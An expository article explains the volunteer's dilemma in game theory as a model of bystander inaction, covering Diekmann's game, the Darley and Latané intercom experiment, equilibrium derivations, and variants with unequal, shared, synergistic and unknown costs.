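# The Volunteer's Dilemma as a Model of Bystander Inaction

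## The game and the bystander experiments behind it

The volunteer's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the dilemma, one person's effort would benefit the whole group, but each member would rather someone else made it. Suppose the power fails in a residential street and the electricity company does not yet know. One call from any household will restore power to every house, and further calls will not restore it any sooner. But the caller has to find the number in the dark and wait on hold, so each household has a reason to let a neighbour call. If they all reason this way, nobody calls and the power stays off.

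Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give a similar case, in which a driver passes a broken traffic signal on a busy road and wonders whether to report it. They note that in both cases one call is enough however many people benefit, so a large group ought to find the job easier than a small one, but each member of a large group also has more people to leave it to.

### Rules and payoffs

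The sociologist Andreas Diekmann formalized the problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n players decides once whether to volunteer, without knowing what the others decide. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b. Each volunteer also bears a cost c, which is greater than zero but smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

| A player's choice | At least one other player volunteers | No other player volunteers |
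|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | b − c | b − c |
| Hold back | b | 0 |

If two people volunteer, each bears the full cost c, and the second adds no benefit. The benefit to each person does not shrink as more people share it, since light in one house takes nothing from the house next door. Everyone knows all this beforehand, including that the power is off and that a call would restore it.

In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) offered some of his student subjects a benefit of 100 points, with a cost of 50 for volunteering. A student who volunteered was sure of 50 points, while one who held back got 100 if somebody else volunteered and nothing otherwise. Holding back therefore gives a higher score on average if the chance that somebody else volunteers is above one half. If the cost were 80, volunteering would guarantee only 20 points, and holding back would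 be better on average if that chance were above one in five.

The volunteer's dilemma differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of people who fail to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Diekmann distinguished the volunteer's dilemma from other social traps by pointing out that it has no option that is best whatever the others do. A player who is certain that nobody else will act should act, so a household alone on its street would ring the company. Once there is a second household, each may leave the call to the other.

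### Pure and mixed equilibrium

Game theorists look for equilibria, the outcomes at which play could settle. An equilibrium, as the mathematician John Nash defined it, is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only their own. It need not be good or fair.

If no household on the street calls, any of them could do better by calling, because b − c is greater than zero, so this is not an equilibrium. If two or more call, any caller could save c by leaving the call to another, so this is not an equilibrium either. If exactly one calls, nobody gains by switching, because the caller would lose a benefit worth more to her than the cost of the call, and a neighbour who also called would bear the cost c for no added benefit. This is a pure equilibrium, meaning that each household makes one definite choice. A street of n households has n pure equilibria, one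 for each household that might be the caller.

These equilibria are all efficient, since everyone gets the benefit and only one household has to call. But the rules don't determine which household that is, and each prefers the equilibria in which another one calls. Diekmann wrote in 1993 that players usually cannot reach such an outcome without coordination. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) makes the same point about games that people play once without communicating. If the neighbours could talk, they could agree on a caller. Diekmann's original paper said that only the version with free communication allows a definitive answer to what a rational player should do.

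In the other kind of equilibrium, called the symmetric mixed equilibrium, identical players all volunteer with the same probability p, and no player can do better by changing strategy. Suppose there are two houses, again with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50, and each calls with probability one half. A household that calls gets 50 for certain. A household that waits gets 100 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages 50, so neither household has a reason to change. No other value of p works. At 0.7, for example, waiting would be worth 70 and both would prefer to wait, while at 0.3 it would be worth 30 and both would prefer to call.

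In the mixed equilibrium, both households wait one time in four, and the power stays off. One time in four both call, and one of them has wasted the effort. On average each household gets 50, which it could have had for certain by always calling. Theorists still take this equilibrium seriously because it is the only one in which both players follow the same strategy. Diekmann noted in 1993 that any theory whose solution cannot depend on how the players are numbered must select it. Individuals need not choose at random, because p can be read as the share of people in a large population who volunteer. Experimenters compare shares of this kind with the theory.

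In groups of more than two, each player becomes less likely to volunteer as the group grows, and the chance that anybody acts also falls. This prediction connects the game to the bystander experiments in social psychology, which were already well known when Diekmann wrote.

### The seizure on the intercom

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing what its members jointly want. But Diekmann's 1985 paper drew on "diffusion of responsibility", a concept he took from Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). In his game everyone loses if everyone holds back, and he wrote that diffusion of responsibility frequently produces that result.

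John Darley and Bibb Latané, social psychologists in New York, took as their starting point Winston Moseley's murder of Kitty Genovese there in 1964. The New York Times had reported that 38 witnesses watched from their apartments and none called the police. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins examined the archives and found no evidence for the 38 witnesses or for their inaction. The newspaper itself called its reporting "flawed" in 2016, according to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism*. Darley and Latané's experiment does not depend on the story, however, and has to be judged on its own design.

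Darley and Latané recruited psychology students at New York University for what they described as a discussion of personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked to the others over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. An early speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only his microphone was open, so no listener could tell what the others were doing. An assistant sat at the end of the hall, and the experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room. They stopped the trial after six minutes.

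The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening. The results below cover 52 women, and the bottom row was calculated rather than observed.

| | No other bystander | One other | Four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Reported before the victim fell silent | 85% | 62% | 31% |
| Time to report, in seconds | 52 | 93 | 166 |
| Calculated chance that at least one bystander would have reported by then | 85% | 86% | 84% |

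Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others could hear it. Tests for personality traits such as alienation and authoritarianism did not predict who would help, and the authors concluded that the number of people thought to be present mattered more than personality.

This design has a serious limit as a test of a game, because each group contained only one real subject. The other voices, including the victim's, were on tape. Darley and Latané therefore measured how often an individual acts when she believes that others could act, but they never observed whether a real group of five would have left the man without help. They tried to calculate this instead. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the percentages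 from the table, this formula gives the victim almost the same chance of being helped by the end of the fit whether one, two or five people are listening. The estimates were worse for five listeners only early on. Forty-five seconds into the fit, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all, but after the first minute the chance of help was high for every group size.

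The experiment Diekmann started from fits the game's prediction that individuals act less often when others are present. It gives no direct evidence that larger groups fail more often, and the calculation suggests that by the end they did not. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, complains that writers often confuse the claim about individuals with the claim about groups, and that some textbooks define the bystander effect as a lower chance that the victim gets help, which is a claim about groups.

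### Four reasons for doing nothing

People may fail to act when others are present for several reasons, but the volunteer's dilemma models only free riding. A free rider knows what is wrong and would deal with it if she were alone, but holds back because someone else may take the trouble instead. As the group grows, her payoffs stay the same and only the likelihood that another person will act changes.

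*The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) follows earlier research in defining diffusion of responsibility, in the psychologists' sense, as "a lower psychological cost of not helping in larger groups". A person who alone lets a stranger die bears all the guilt, but if five people do, each may feel only a fifth of it. This differs from free riding, in which a bystander waits because someone else might help. A free rider who became certain that nobody else would help would act, while someone who feels less responsible because others are present may still do nothing.

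Researchers do not consistently distinguish the psychological diffusion of responsibility from free riding. Darley and Latané's reasons for bystander inaction included shared responsibility and shared blame, but also the thought that somebody else must already be helping, which is close to a free rider's expectation that someone else will help. Przepiorka and Diekmann use "diffusion of responsibility" for the fall in p that the game predicts. Campos-Mercade points out that other economists and sociologists do the same, and he reserves the phrase for the psychological effect.

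Pluralistic ignorance concerns what people believe is happening. Events are often ambiguous, and a bystander who sees others sitting calmly may conclude that there is no emergency. In the standard demonstration, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported it. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, when students sat in groups of three, somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, even though it had filled the room by the end. Students in the other five groups may have looked at one another and decided that the smoke was harmless, rather than hoping that someone else would report it.

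The remaining explanation is fear of being judged for a mistaken reaction, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension or audience inhibition. A person who shouts "fire" at a harmless puff of steam looks foolish, and more so in front of others. Including this embarrassment in c would change the game, because c is the same in a group of two as in a group of fifty, while the embarrassment grows with the audience.

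Latané and Darley later described a bystander's decision as a sequence of steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* sets out. The bystander has to notice the event, then interpret it as an emergency, then decide that she is responsible for acting. Pluralistic ignorance affects the second step and diffusion of responsibility the third. The players in Diekmann's game have already completed the first two steps when it begins.

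The intercom ruled out pluralistic ignorance, because no subject could see another's calm face. Fear of looking foolish, which Darley and Latané mention, was present, but it also affected the student who thought she was the only listener. Stalder reports that Latané and a colleague, Steve Nida, later argued that only diffusion of responsibility operates when bystanders know of each other but cannot communicate. Their scheme did not treat free riding separately. If free riding is included, the drop from 85% to 31% has two possible causes, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

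The subjects' actions and remarks do not look much like a bet that someone else would help. Those who had stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands, and many asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these subjects were still undecided about helping, rather than having chosen not to. Subjects in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but unaffected by them. Their behaviour contradicts this, so their testimony is weak evidence about motives in either direction. In one variation, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five women in that condition reported the seizure, although a free rider might have been expected to leave it to him. But five is a very small sample, and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill.

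According to Campos-Mercade, reading such a scene as a volunteer's dilemma requires two assumptions. The first is that the bystanders care about the victim's welfare, since otherwise the rescue brings them no benefit b. The second is that they believe the other bystanders care too, and hold back because of that belief. He calls both assumptions strong and hard to test in the field, where people may also help because it makes them feel good or to follow a social norm.

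## Theory: why each person, and the group, acts less often as numbers grow

If both of Campos-Mercade's assumptions hold, every bystander wants the problem solved and expects the others to want it too. The volunteer's dilemma then gives the exact probability that each person acts, and from it the probability that anyone does. Both fall as the group grows. The group's decline is less intuitive than the individual one, because each extra person is also someone else who might act.

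### Deriving the volunteering rate

Suppose each of a household's n − 1 neighbours on the dark street calls the company with the same probability p, independently of the others. If the household calls, it gets b − c for certain. If it waits, it gets b unless all the neighbours wait too, in which case it gets nothing. Each neighbour waits with probability 1 − p, so all n − 1 wait with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and waiting is worth b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] on average.

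In the symmetric mixed equilibrium the two options must be equally good. If calling paid more, every household would call for certain, and if waiting paid more, none would. Neither outcome is an equilibrium. So

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

Cancelling b on both sides leaves c = b × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by b gives

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

As p rises from 0 to 1, the left-hand side falls steadily from 1 to 0, so exactly one value of p satisfies the equation. Taking the (n − 1)th root gives that value:

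p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, derives the formula in the same way for witnesses deciding whether to report a crime. Cost and benefit affect p only through their ratio, c/b, so doubling both changes nothing. A higher cost lowers p and a higher benefit raises it. A larger group also lowers p, because c/b is less than one, and higher roots of such a fraction are closer to one. The formula doesn't work for a single household, because 1/(n − 1) would require dividing by zero, but a household with no neighbours calls because it has nobody to wait for.

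The power stays off only if all n households wait, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Substituting the equilibrium value of p turns this into

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

and the group success rate is one minus that. The table gives both quantities for a benefit of 10, first with a cost of 5 and then with a cost of 1.

| Group size n | p, cost 5 | Group success, cost 5 | p, cost 1 | Group success, cost 1 |
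|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Limit for very large groups | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5. In equilibrium, the group of 100 succeeds about 50% of the time, only two percentage points less often than the group of 15. In her other version, the cost was 8 euros, and the equilibrium success rate is only 28% for groups of 3 and 21% for groups of 15. If the cost were 1 euro, a group of 15 would still act more than 90% of the time. At any of these costs, individuals act much less often as the group grows, but the group fails often only when the cost is high relative to what one person gains.

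Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, describes both declines as fairly robust to changes in the game, but adds that experiments typically find only the decline in individual volunteering.

### Why the group does worse

If each household called with a fixed probability of one half, a street of fifteen would almost never stay dark, since fifteen coin tosses rarely all come up tails. In the game, however, each household becomes less likely to call as the number of households grows. Whether a larger street is more likely to stay dark depends on whether this drop outweighs the effect of having more potential callers.

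The equation (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b means that the chance of all the others waiting must equal c/b at every group size. With a cost of 5, that chance is one half. If a household thought the chance was higher, it would certainly call, and if it thought the chance was lower, it would certainly wait. Only at one half is it willing to do either. The chance that somebody else will call is therefore the same whether a household has one neighbour or fourteen, because each of the fourteen is less likely to call, by just enough to offset their greater number.

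The street stays dark if every household waits. The chance that all the others wait is c/b, and the chance that a given household waits is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody calls is c/b multiplied by 1 − p. With two households this is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With three it is 0.5 × 0.71, or 0.35, and with fifteen it is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.48. The failure rate rises because c/b stays the same while 1 − p rises towards one as the group grows. To keep the success rate at the 0.75 that two households achieve, each of three households would have to call with probability 0.37, and each of fifteen with probability 0.09, but the equilibrium probabilities are 0.29 and 0.05.

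In Osborne's example, residents are less likely to report a broken streetlight outside a block of flats than one among scattered houses. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, applies the model to animals that spot an approaching predator. An alarm call spoils the ambush, which helps the whole group, but may draw the predator to the caller. He too finds that a larger group of unrelated animals is less likely to be warned, and calls this "perhaps less intuitive" than the finding that each animal is less likely to call.

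Both declines depend on the number of volunteers needed staying the same as the group grows. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, study tasks that fail when more than a fixed number of people hold back, so a larger group needs more people to cooperate. For example, a hacker might attack an organisation only if enough employees have left a way in. If the burden of cooperating is small enough, the share of people who cooperate at the stable outcome they analyse rises towards one as the group grows, while the chance that the task succeeds may rise or fall, depending on that burden.

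### The ceiling on failure

Because the failure rate is c/b multiplied by a number below one, it stays below c/b however large the group. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, a city of a million households still reports the fault at least half the time. In Archetti's worked example, the cost of the alarm is 0.3 of the damage the predator does if nobody calls, so the chance that no animal calls stays below 0.3. It is 0.09 in a group of two, 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.29 in a group of fifty.

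Moving from one player to two raises the failure rate from zero to (c/b)². The rate approaches c/b as the group grows, so the second person accounts for a fraction c/b of the total possible increase. That fraction is half when the cost is half the benefit, but only a tenth when the cost is a tenth of the benefit, in which case the rest of the increase builds up slowly as more people arrive.

The b in this ratio is a single player's gain, not the group's total. If a million households would each gain 10 from one call that costs the caller 5, the total gain is ten million, but in equilibrium there is still an almost 50% chance that nobody calls. Adding people who would benefit does not lower the ceiling, because each player counts only her own gain.

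Larger groups can also waste more effort. With a cost of 1, the average number of callers rises from 1.8 in a group of two to about 2.3 in a group of fifteen, although the chance that nobody calls also rises. With a cost of 5, the average falls from 1.0 to 0.7. The average and the chance of no call can rise together because the number of callers varies more in larger groups. Two households that each call with probability 0.9 nearly always produce one or two calls. Among hundreds of households that each call very rarely, an average of 2.3 includes evenings with five calls and evenings with none.

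Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, find the same pattern in games that need two or more volunteers. Once groups are large enough, adding members raises the expected number of contributors if the cost of contributing is low and lowers it if the cost is high.

### What each player can expect

Calling and waiting are equally good in the mixed equilibrium, so each household's expected payoff is b − c, the same as from calling for certain, however many households there are. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, that is 5. In a street of two, a household has light 75% of the time, worth 7.5, and calls half the time, at an average cost of 2.5. In a street of fifteen, it has light 52% of the time, worth 5.24, and its average cost of calling is only 0.24. A household on its own gets 10 at a cost of 5.

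So the players lose nothing, on average, when the group grows. They have light less often, but they also make fewer calls, and the two changes cancel exactly. Nöldeke and Peña note that this holds only when one volunteer is enough. If the task needs two or more, they prove that the average payoff falls as the group grows, even in the best equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. Someone who depends on the players without being one of them, like the man having a seizure over the intercom, saves nothing when a listener stays in her room. If his listeners played this game at a cost of half the benefit, his chance of help would fall from 100% with one listener to 75% with two, and nothing would offset that loss for him.

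In his original paper, Diekmann called the payoffs of the mixed equilibrium very low. A player who follows it takes a risk for an average payoff that she could secure by volunteering. Volunteering is her maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result, so cautious people might all volunteer. But each would then see that the others were already volunteering and that she could avoid the cost by not doing so.

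In 1985, Diekmann considered superrationality as a possible way out. It assumes that people who reason identically will choose identically, so each should volunteer with the probability that would be best if everybody used it. For fifteen households with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, that probability is 0.22, more than four times the equilibrium rate. The street would then get its light back 97% of the time, and each household would average about 8.7 instead of 5. But Diekmann pointed out that this is not an equilibrium. If the other fourteen households behaved this way, the chance that none of them called would be only one in thirty. A household that always waited would average 9.7, so each household would do better by waiting.

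### One caller or many who might call

The game also has n pure equilibria, in each of which one household calls and the others wait. Kopányi-Peuker compares the group's total earnings, which are nb − c with one certain caller and n(b − c) in the mixed equilibrium. For fifteen households at the usual stakes, these totals are 145 and 75. The group earns less in the mixed equilibrium because nobody calls on nearly half of all occasions. Wasted calls account for none of the gap in this case, because the households spend 3.6 on calls on average, less than the 5 that a single certain caller spends.

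If one person is certain to call, she receives b − c, the same as her average payoff in the mixed equilibrium, and everybody else receives b, which is more. In a group of two or more, then, having a single caller makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, which raises the question of why theorists predict the mixed equilibrium at all.

Theorists focus on the symmetric mixed equilibrium mainly because identical strangers have no way to decide who will call. Osborne asks of an equilibrium in which player 1 calls, "who is player 1?" The number is the theorist's label, which bystanders can't see. Diekmann notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory selects the mixed equilibrium for the same reason. Nöldeke and Peña call what the strangers lack "role identification", and write that its absence is the standard justification in evolutionary game theory for studying only symmetric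 outcomes.

A weakness of the mixed equilibrium is that no player has a positive reason to follow it. When the others volunteer at the rate p, every choice, including never volunteering, gives the same expected payoff. The rate stays in place because people across the population learn from experience or copy the successful. They volunteer more often when the rate is below p, since volunteering then has a higher payoff than waiting, and less often when it is above p.

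Konrad and Morath's *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations* examines a related process, in which a limited number of individuals differ in how likely they are to volunteer. In a direct comparison of two types, the one that volunteers less has the advantage. Over the long run, populations of volunteering types also occur, more commonly when groups are small and the benefit is large, but they disappear as group size approaches infinity. Like the formula for p, this result links larger groups to less volunteering, though it is derived differently.

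Osborne separates two conditions for an equilibrium. Each player must choose the best response to what she believes the others will do, and her belief must be correct. A person who faces an emergency once in her life, among strangers, has had no chance to learn how often such people act. Experience could correct her beliefs, but if she gained it with the same companions each time, they would also have a shared history that could help them coordinate. Nöldeke and Peña accept that their symmetric approach does not fit groups whose members meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. The mixed equilibrium therefore fits best where people often face the same kind of situation, but with different strangers each time.

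### Duty-holders, turns and conventions

If everyone on the street knows that the household at number 7 handles faults, the others wait for it to call. Number 7 does call, because nobody else will and b − c is more than the zero it would get if no one called. The arrangement needs no enforcement, since no household can gain by departing from it, and it works as well for a thousand households as for two.

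However, a single duty-holder cannot call when she is away. Suppose number 7 is away on two evenings in five, and the neighbours know this but cannot tell which evenings. A neighbour who waits gets 10 with probability 0.6, an average of 6, while one who calls gets 5. They all still wait, and the power stays off on two evenings in five. In general, nobody has a reason to stand in for the duty-holder until her chance of failing exceeds c/b, which is also the upper limit on the chance of failure in the mixed equilibrium. If calling cost 1, a neighbour would step in once number 7 was away more than one evening in ten.

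If fifteen households on a street take turns handling faults, each averages 10 − 5/15, or about 9.7 per fault, against 5 in the mixed equilibrium. Archetti makes this comparison for animals and finds that perfect alternation always does better than the mixed equilibrium. Alternation requires a group with stable membership whose members know whose turn it is. Florida scrub jays live in family groups and take turns watching for predators, with little overlap. Their groups include helpers that do not breed, which gives the birds an obvious basis for dividing the work, but Archetti notes that such differences do not seem to be necessary. Arabian babblers also cooperate as sentinels, and they differ little in how often they call.

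A convention can help even if it only narrows down who might volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker mentions in a footnote that the game has other equilibria, in which some players never volunteer and the rest do so with some probability. If everyone on a street of fifteen houses expects only the two beside the substation to call, those two are in a two-player game, and the street gets its light back 75% of the time instead of 52%. The other thirteen do better by waiting, which gives them 7.5 on average, than by calling, which would give them 5.

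The convention can be arbitrary, as long as everyone recognises it and expects the others to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a "prominent solution". Diekmann applied the idea in his 1993 paper to groups in which one member loses less by acting than the others would, which makes that member the obvious volunteer.

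## Theory: unequal, shared and uncertain costs

The symmetric game assumes that a call costs every household the same, that each caller bears the full cost, that everyone knows the costs and the number of neighbours, and that one call is enough. Few real groups meet all four conditions. When the conditions are relaxed one at a time, people still volunteer less often as the group grows in almost every variant. The game's other prediction, that larger groups succeed less often, is much less robust, and in several variants larger groups succeed more often.

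### When one player can act more cheaply

Suppose two households share the dark street and each would gain 10 from the light. The first keeps the company's number by the phone, so a call costs it 2. The second has to look up the number, so a call costs it 6. Their cost-benefit ratios are 0.2 and 0.6.

In the mixed equilibrium, each household must expect the same payoff from calling as from waiting. The first household gets 8 by calling, and waiting is also worth 8 to it only if the second calls with probability 0.8. The second gets 4 by calling, so the first must call with probability 0.4. The household with the lower cost of calling is therefore half as likely to call as the other. The probability that both wait and the power stays off is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.

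This happens because each household's probability of calling depends on the other's cost, not its own. If the first household's cost fell from 2 to 1, it would still call with probability 0.4, but the second household's probability would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, making it more likely that someone calls.

Diekmann worked out the general rule in 1993. The chance that nobody acts is the (n − 1)th root of the product of all the players' cost-benefit ratios. Dividing that chance by one player's own ratio gives the chance that this player holds back, so players with lower ratios are more likely to hold back. He gave the example of three bystanders watching someone drown, only one of whom can swim, where this equilibrium predicts that the non-swimmers will jump in. He called the result "very paradoxical" and doubted that real people would behave this way.

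*Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019) re-examines the paradox, beginning with a case that would fit it, the parable of the Good Samaritan. A priest and a Levite pass an injured Israelite, and a Samaritan stops, although the hostility between Samaritans and Israelites gives him the highest cost of helping.

Diekmann expected the player with the lower cost of volunteering to act, because this was the prominent solution. He found further support in risk dominance, a concept from Harsanyi and Selten's equilibrium theory that compares two equilibria when players are unsure which one the others have in mind. In a two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone.

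In the equilibrium where the first household calls, it would lose 8 by failing to call and the second would lose 6 by calling needlessly, so the product of the losses is 48. In the equilibrium where the second household calls, it would lose 4 by failing to call and the first would lose 2 by calling needlessly, so the product is 8. The first equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant by a wide margin. The first household should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that the second will call, while the second should wait if it is more than 40% sure that the first will. If each has no idea what the other will do and puts the chance of a call at one half, the first calls and the second waits.

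For larger groups, Diekmann published only a proof sketch that Selten had sent him. Kawagoe and colleagues considered it incomplete and proved the result for any mix of players with low and high costs of volunteering, using an extension of risk dominance to many players. They also concluded from experiments that risk dominance poorly predicts who volunteers in groups of more than two.

### Larger groups with one cheap volunteer

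With more than two players, there may be no equilibrium in which everybody randomises. If a third household joins the street, with a cost of 6 like the second, the product of the ratios becomes 0.072 and its square root is 0.27. The first household would then have to wait with probability 0.27 divided by 0.2, which is more than one, so no such equilibrium exists. Several others remain, but the two high-cost households behave alike in only one of them, where the low-cost household calls for certain. The rule that the players' numbering should not matter favours the mixed equilibrium among identical strangers, but here it selects the equilibrium in which the low-cost household calls.

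Kawagoe and colleagues give the exact condition under which groups with two levels of cost have an equilibrium where every member sometimes volunteers. Diekmann had shown only that this equilibrium always exists when costs are equal or there are two players. If one member has a lower cost than the rest, it disappears once the group is large enough, and the difference in cost need not be large. In one of Diekmann's cases, the benefit is 100, one player has a cost of 40 and four have a cost of 50. The low-cost player volunteers in equilibrium with a probability of only 0.006, against about 0.2 for each of the others. Adding a sixth player with a cost of 50 would eliminate this equilibrium.

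Diekmann remarked that with unequal costs, a group's chance of success need not fall as the group grows. This holds if the larger group also has volunteers with lower costs. Three people with cost-to-benefit ratios of 0.4 fail 25% of the time, while two people with ratios of 0.6 fail 36% of the time. But a person who joins an existing group will randomise along with the others only if her ratio exceeds the rate at which they already fail, and the failure rate then rises. If her ratio is below that rate, the equilibrium in which everyone randomises disappears, and she becomes the obvious person to act.

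Unequal costs can solve the dilemma if everyone knows who has the lowest cost of helping and expects her to act. If the others wait for her but she does not know it, the inequality makes inaction more likely.

### Splitting the cost

A phone call costs the caller the same whether or not a neighbour also calls, but some other kinds of help cost each person less when several people help. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, mention that bystanders who protect a crime victim together each run less risk of injury, and that restaurant customers feel less embarrassed about confronting a smoker if others complain too. In their version of the model, the volunteers divide the cost c equally.

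Suppose two households each gain 10 if the streetlight is repaired, and callers split a total cost of 5. A household that calls pays 5 if it is alone and 2.5 if the other calls too. If the other calls with probability p, calling is worth 5 + 2.5p on average and waiting is worth 10p. Calling and waiting are worth the same when p is two thirds, compared with one half when each caller pays in full. If both households call with these probabilities, the light is repaired 89% of the time when they share the cost and 75% when they don't.

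Weesie and Franzen prove that splitting the cost equally among volunteers always makes people more likely to volunteer and groups more likely to succeed, though the group's chance of success rises by at most about 21 percentage points. Both probabilities still fall as the group grows, and the chance of success approaches a limit below one. Splitting lowers a volunteer's cost only if others also volunteer, and in a very large group with these payoffs the average number of volunteers settles at about 1.3, so a volunteer can't rely on sharing the cost.

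Sharing also gives players a better reason to follow the equilibrium, because its average payoff is now higher than the b − c that volunteering guarantees (6.7 versus 5 for the two households).

Volunteers can also share a cost by drawing lots to choose one of them to bear all of it. People who care only about their average payoff will volunteer as often under this rule as when the volunteers split the cost. People who dislike risk will volunteer less often under the lottery, because it exposes them to the full cost, and people who enjoy risk will volunteer more often. Weesie and Franzen point out that the whole group would do better to agree beforehand on a lottery among all its members, because nobody could then avoid the draw by not volunteering, and the job would always get done.

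### When extra volunteers make the job cheaper

Equal splitting keeps the total cost constant. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, instead makes each volunteer's cost shrink exponentially as others join. It sets the benefit b at 1 and gives each of k volunteers a cost of cᵏ. With c at 0.5, a lone volunteer bears 0.5, two bear 0.25 each, and three bear 0.125 each, so the total stays at 0.5 with two volunteers and drops to 0.375 with three. If c is above 0.5, the total rises at first and falls only once enough people have joined. The paper's examples are countries that patrol against pirates and employees who report misconduct together, since retaliating against one person is easier than retaliating against twenty.

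The equilibrium is simple to derive. A volunteer starts with a cost of c, and each of the other n − 1 players multiplies it by c if she also volunteers and by 1 if she does not. On average each of them multiplies it by 1 − p + cp, so the expected cost is c × (1 − p + cp)ⁿ⁻¹. A player who waits loses the benefit of 1 if nobody else volunteers, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Players randomise when these are equal:

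c × (1 − p + cp)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Taking the (n − 1)th root of both sides, and writing r for c^(1/(n − 1)), gives

p = (1 − r) / (1 − r + rc)

and the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)ⁿ. In very large groups this approaches c^(1/c). The next table compares group success under the three cost rules when a lone volunteer's cost is half the benefit.

| Group size n | Each volunteer pays in full | Volunteers split the cost equally | Each of k volunteers pays cᵏ |
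|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Limit for very large groups | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

At this cost, success still falls with group size under all three rules, but the 2025 paper proves that its rule can reverse the decline. Individuals volunteer less often in larger groups at any cost, but how the group's success changes with size depends on two thresholds for c. Below the lower threshold, success rises with every added player. Between the two, it first falls and then rises. Above the higher one, it falls throughout, as in Diekmann's game. The paper proves that the thresholds exist but does not calculate them. Solving the equations numerically gives values of about 0.15 and 0.35.

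With c at 0.3, for instance, the group fails 1.3% of the time with two members and 2.1% with six, after which the rate declines towards 1.8%. The failure rate is small wherever the reversal occurs. Groups of every size fail less than 5% of the time when c is below 0.35, and even two players fail less than once in a thousand attempts when it is below 0.15. The synergy matters mainly because it makes failure rare, and it matters much less whether the remaining failures become more or less common with size.

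The paper also finds that, for low costs and small groups, randomising can be better for the players as a whole than having one designated volunteer. With two players and c at 0.2, the pair earns 1.8 in total if one of them always acts and about 1.9 in the mixed equilibrium, because two volunteers bear a combined cost of only 0.08. These low-cost results depend on a second volunteer reducing the total cost, in this case by more than half. That assumption is plausible when the danger lies in acting alone, but it does not fit the power cut, where a second call does not make the first less costly. It also cannot explain why large groups succeed in laboratory games whose rules make each volunteer bear the full cost.

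### Unknown costs

So far all the players have known one another's costs, but bystanders usually know only their own. In that case, a household calls if its cost is below some cutoff and waits if it is above, and the chance that someone calls depends on how widely costs may vary.

Let the benefit be 10 again, and suppose that each household's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A household whose cost is exactly at the cutoff does equally well by calling or waiting, so the cutoff divided by the benefit equals the chance that all the other households have costs above the cutoff. The cutoff is 5 for two households, 3.8 for three and 1.3 for fifteen. Each household is less likely to call in a larger group, but the chance that at least one calls rises from 75% to 76% and then to 88%, because among fifteen households one is likely to have a very low cost.

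Suppose instead that costs lie between 4.5 and 5.5. Two households still succeed 75% of the time, but three succeed 67% of the time and fifteen only 57%. With so little variation in cost, the game behaves much like Diekmann's. As the group becomes very large, the failure rate approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the benefit, which is zero in the first example and 0.45 in the second.

Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that with enough uncertainty about costs, larger groups may be more likely to succeed. He also analysed versions in which players can watch each other and decide how long to wait.

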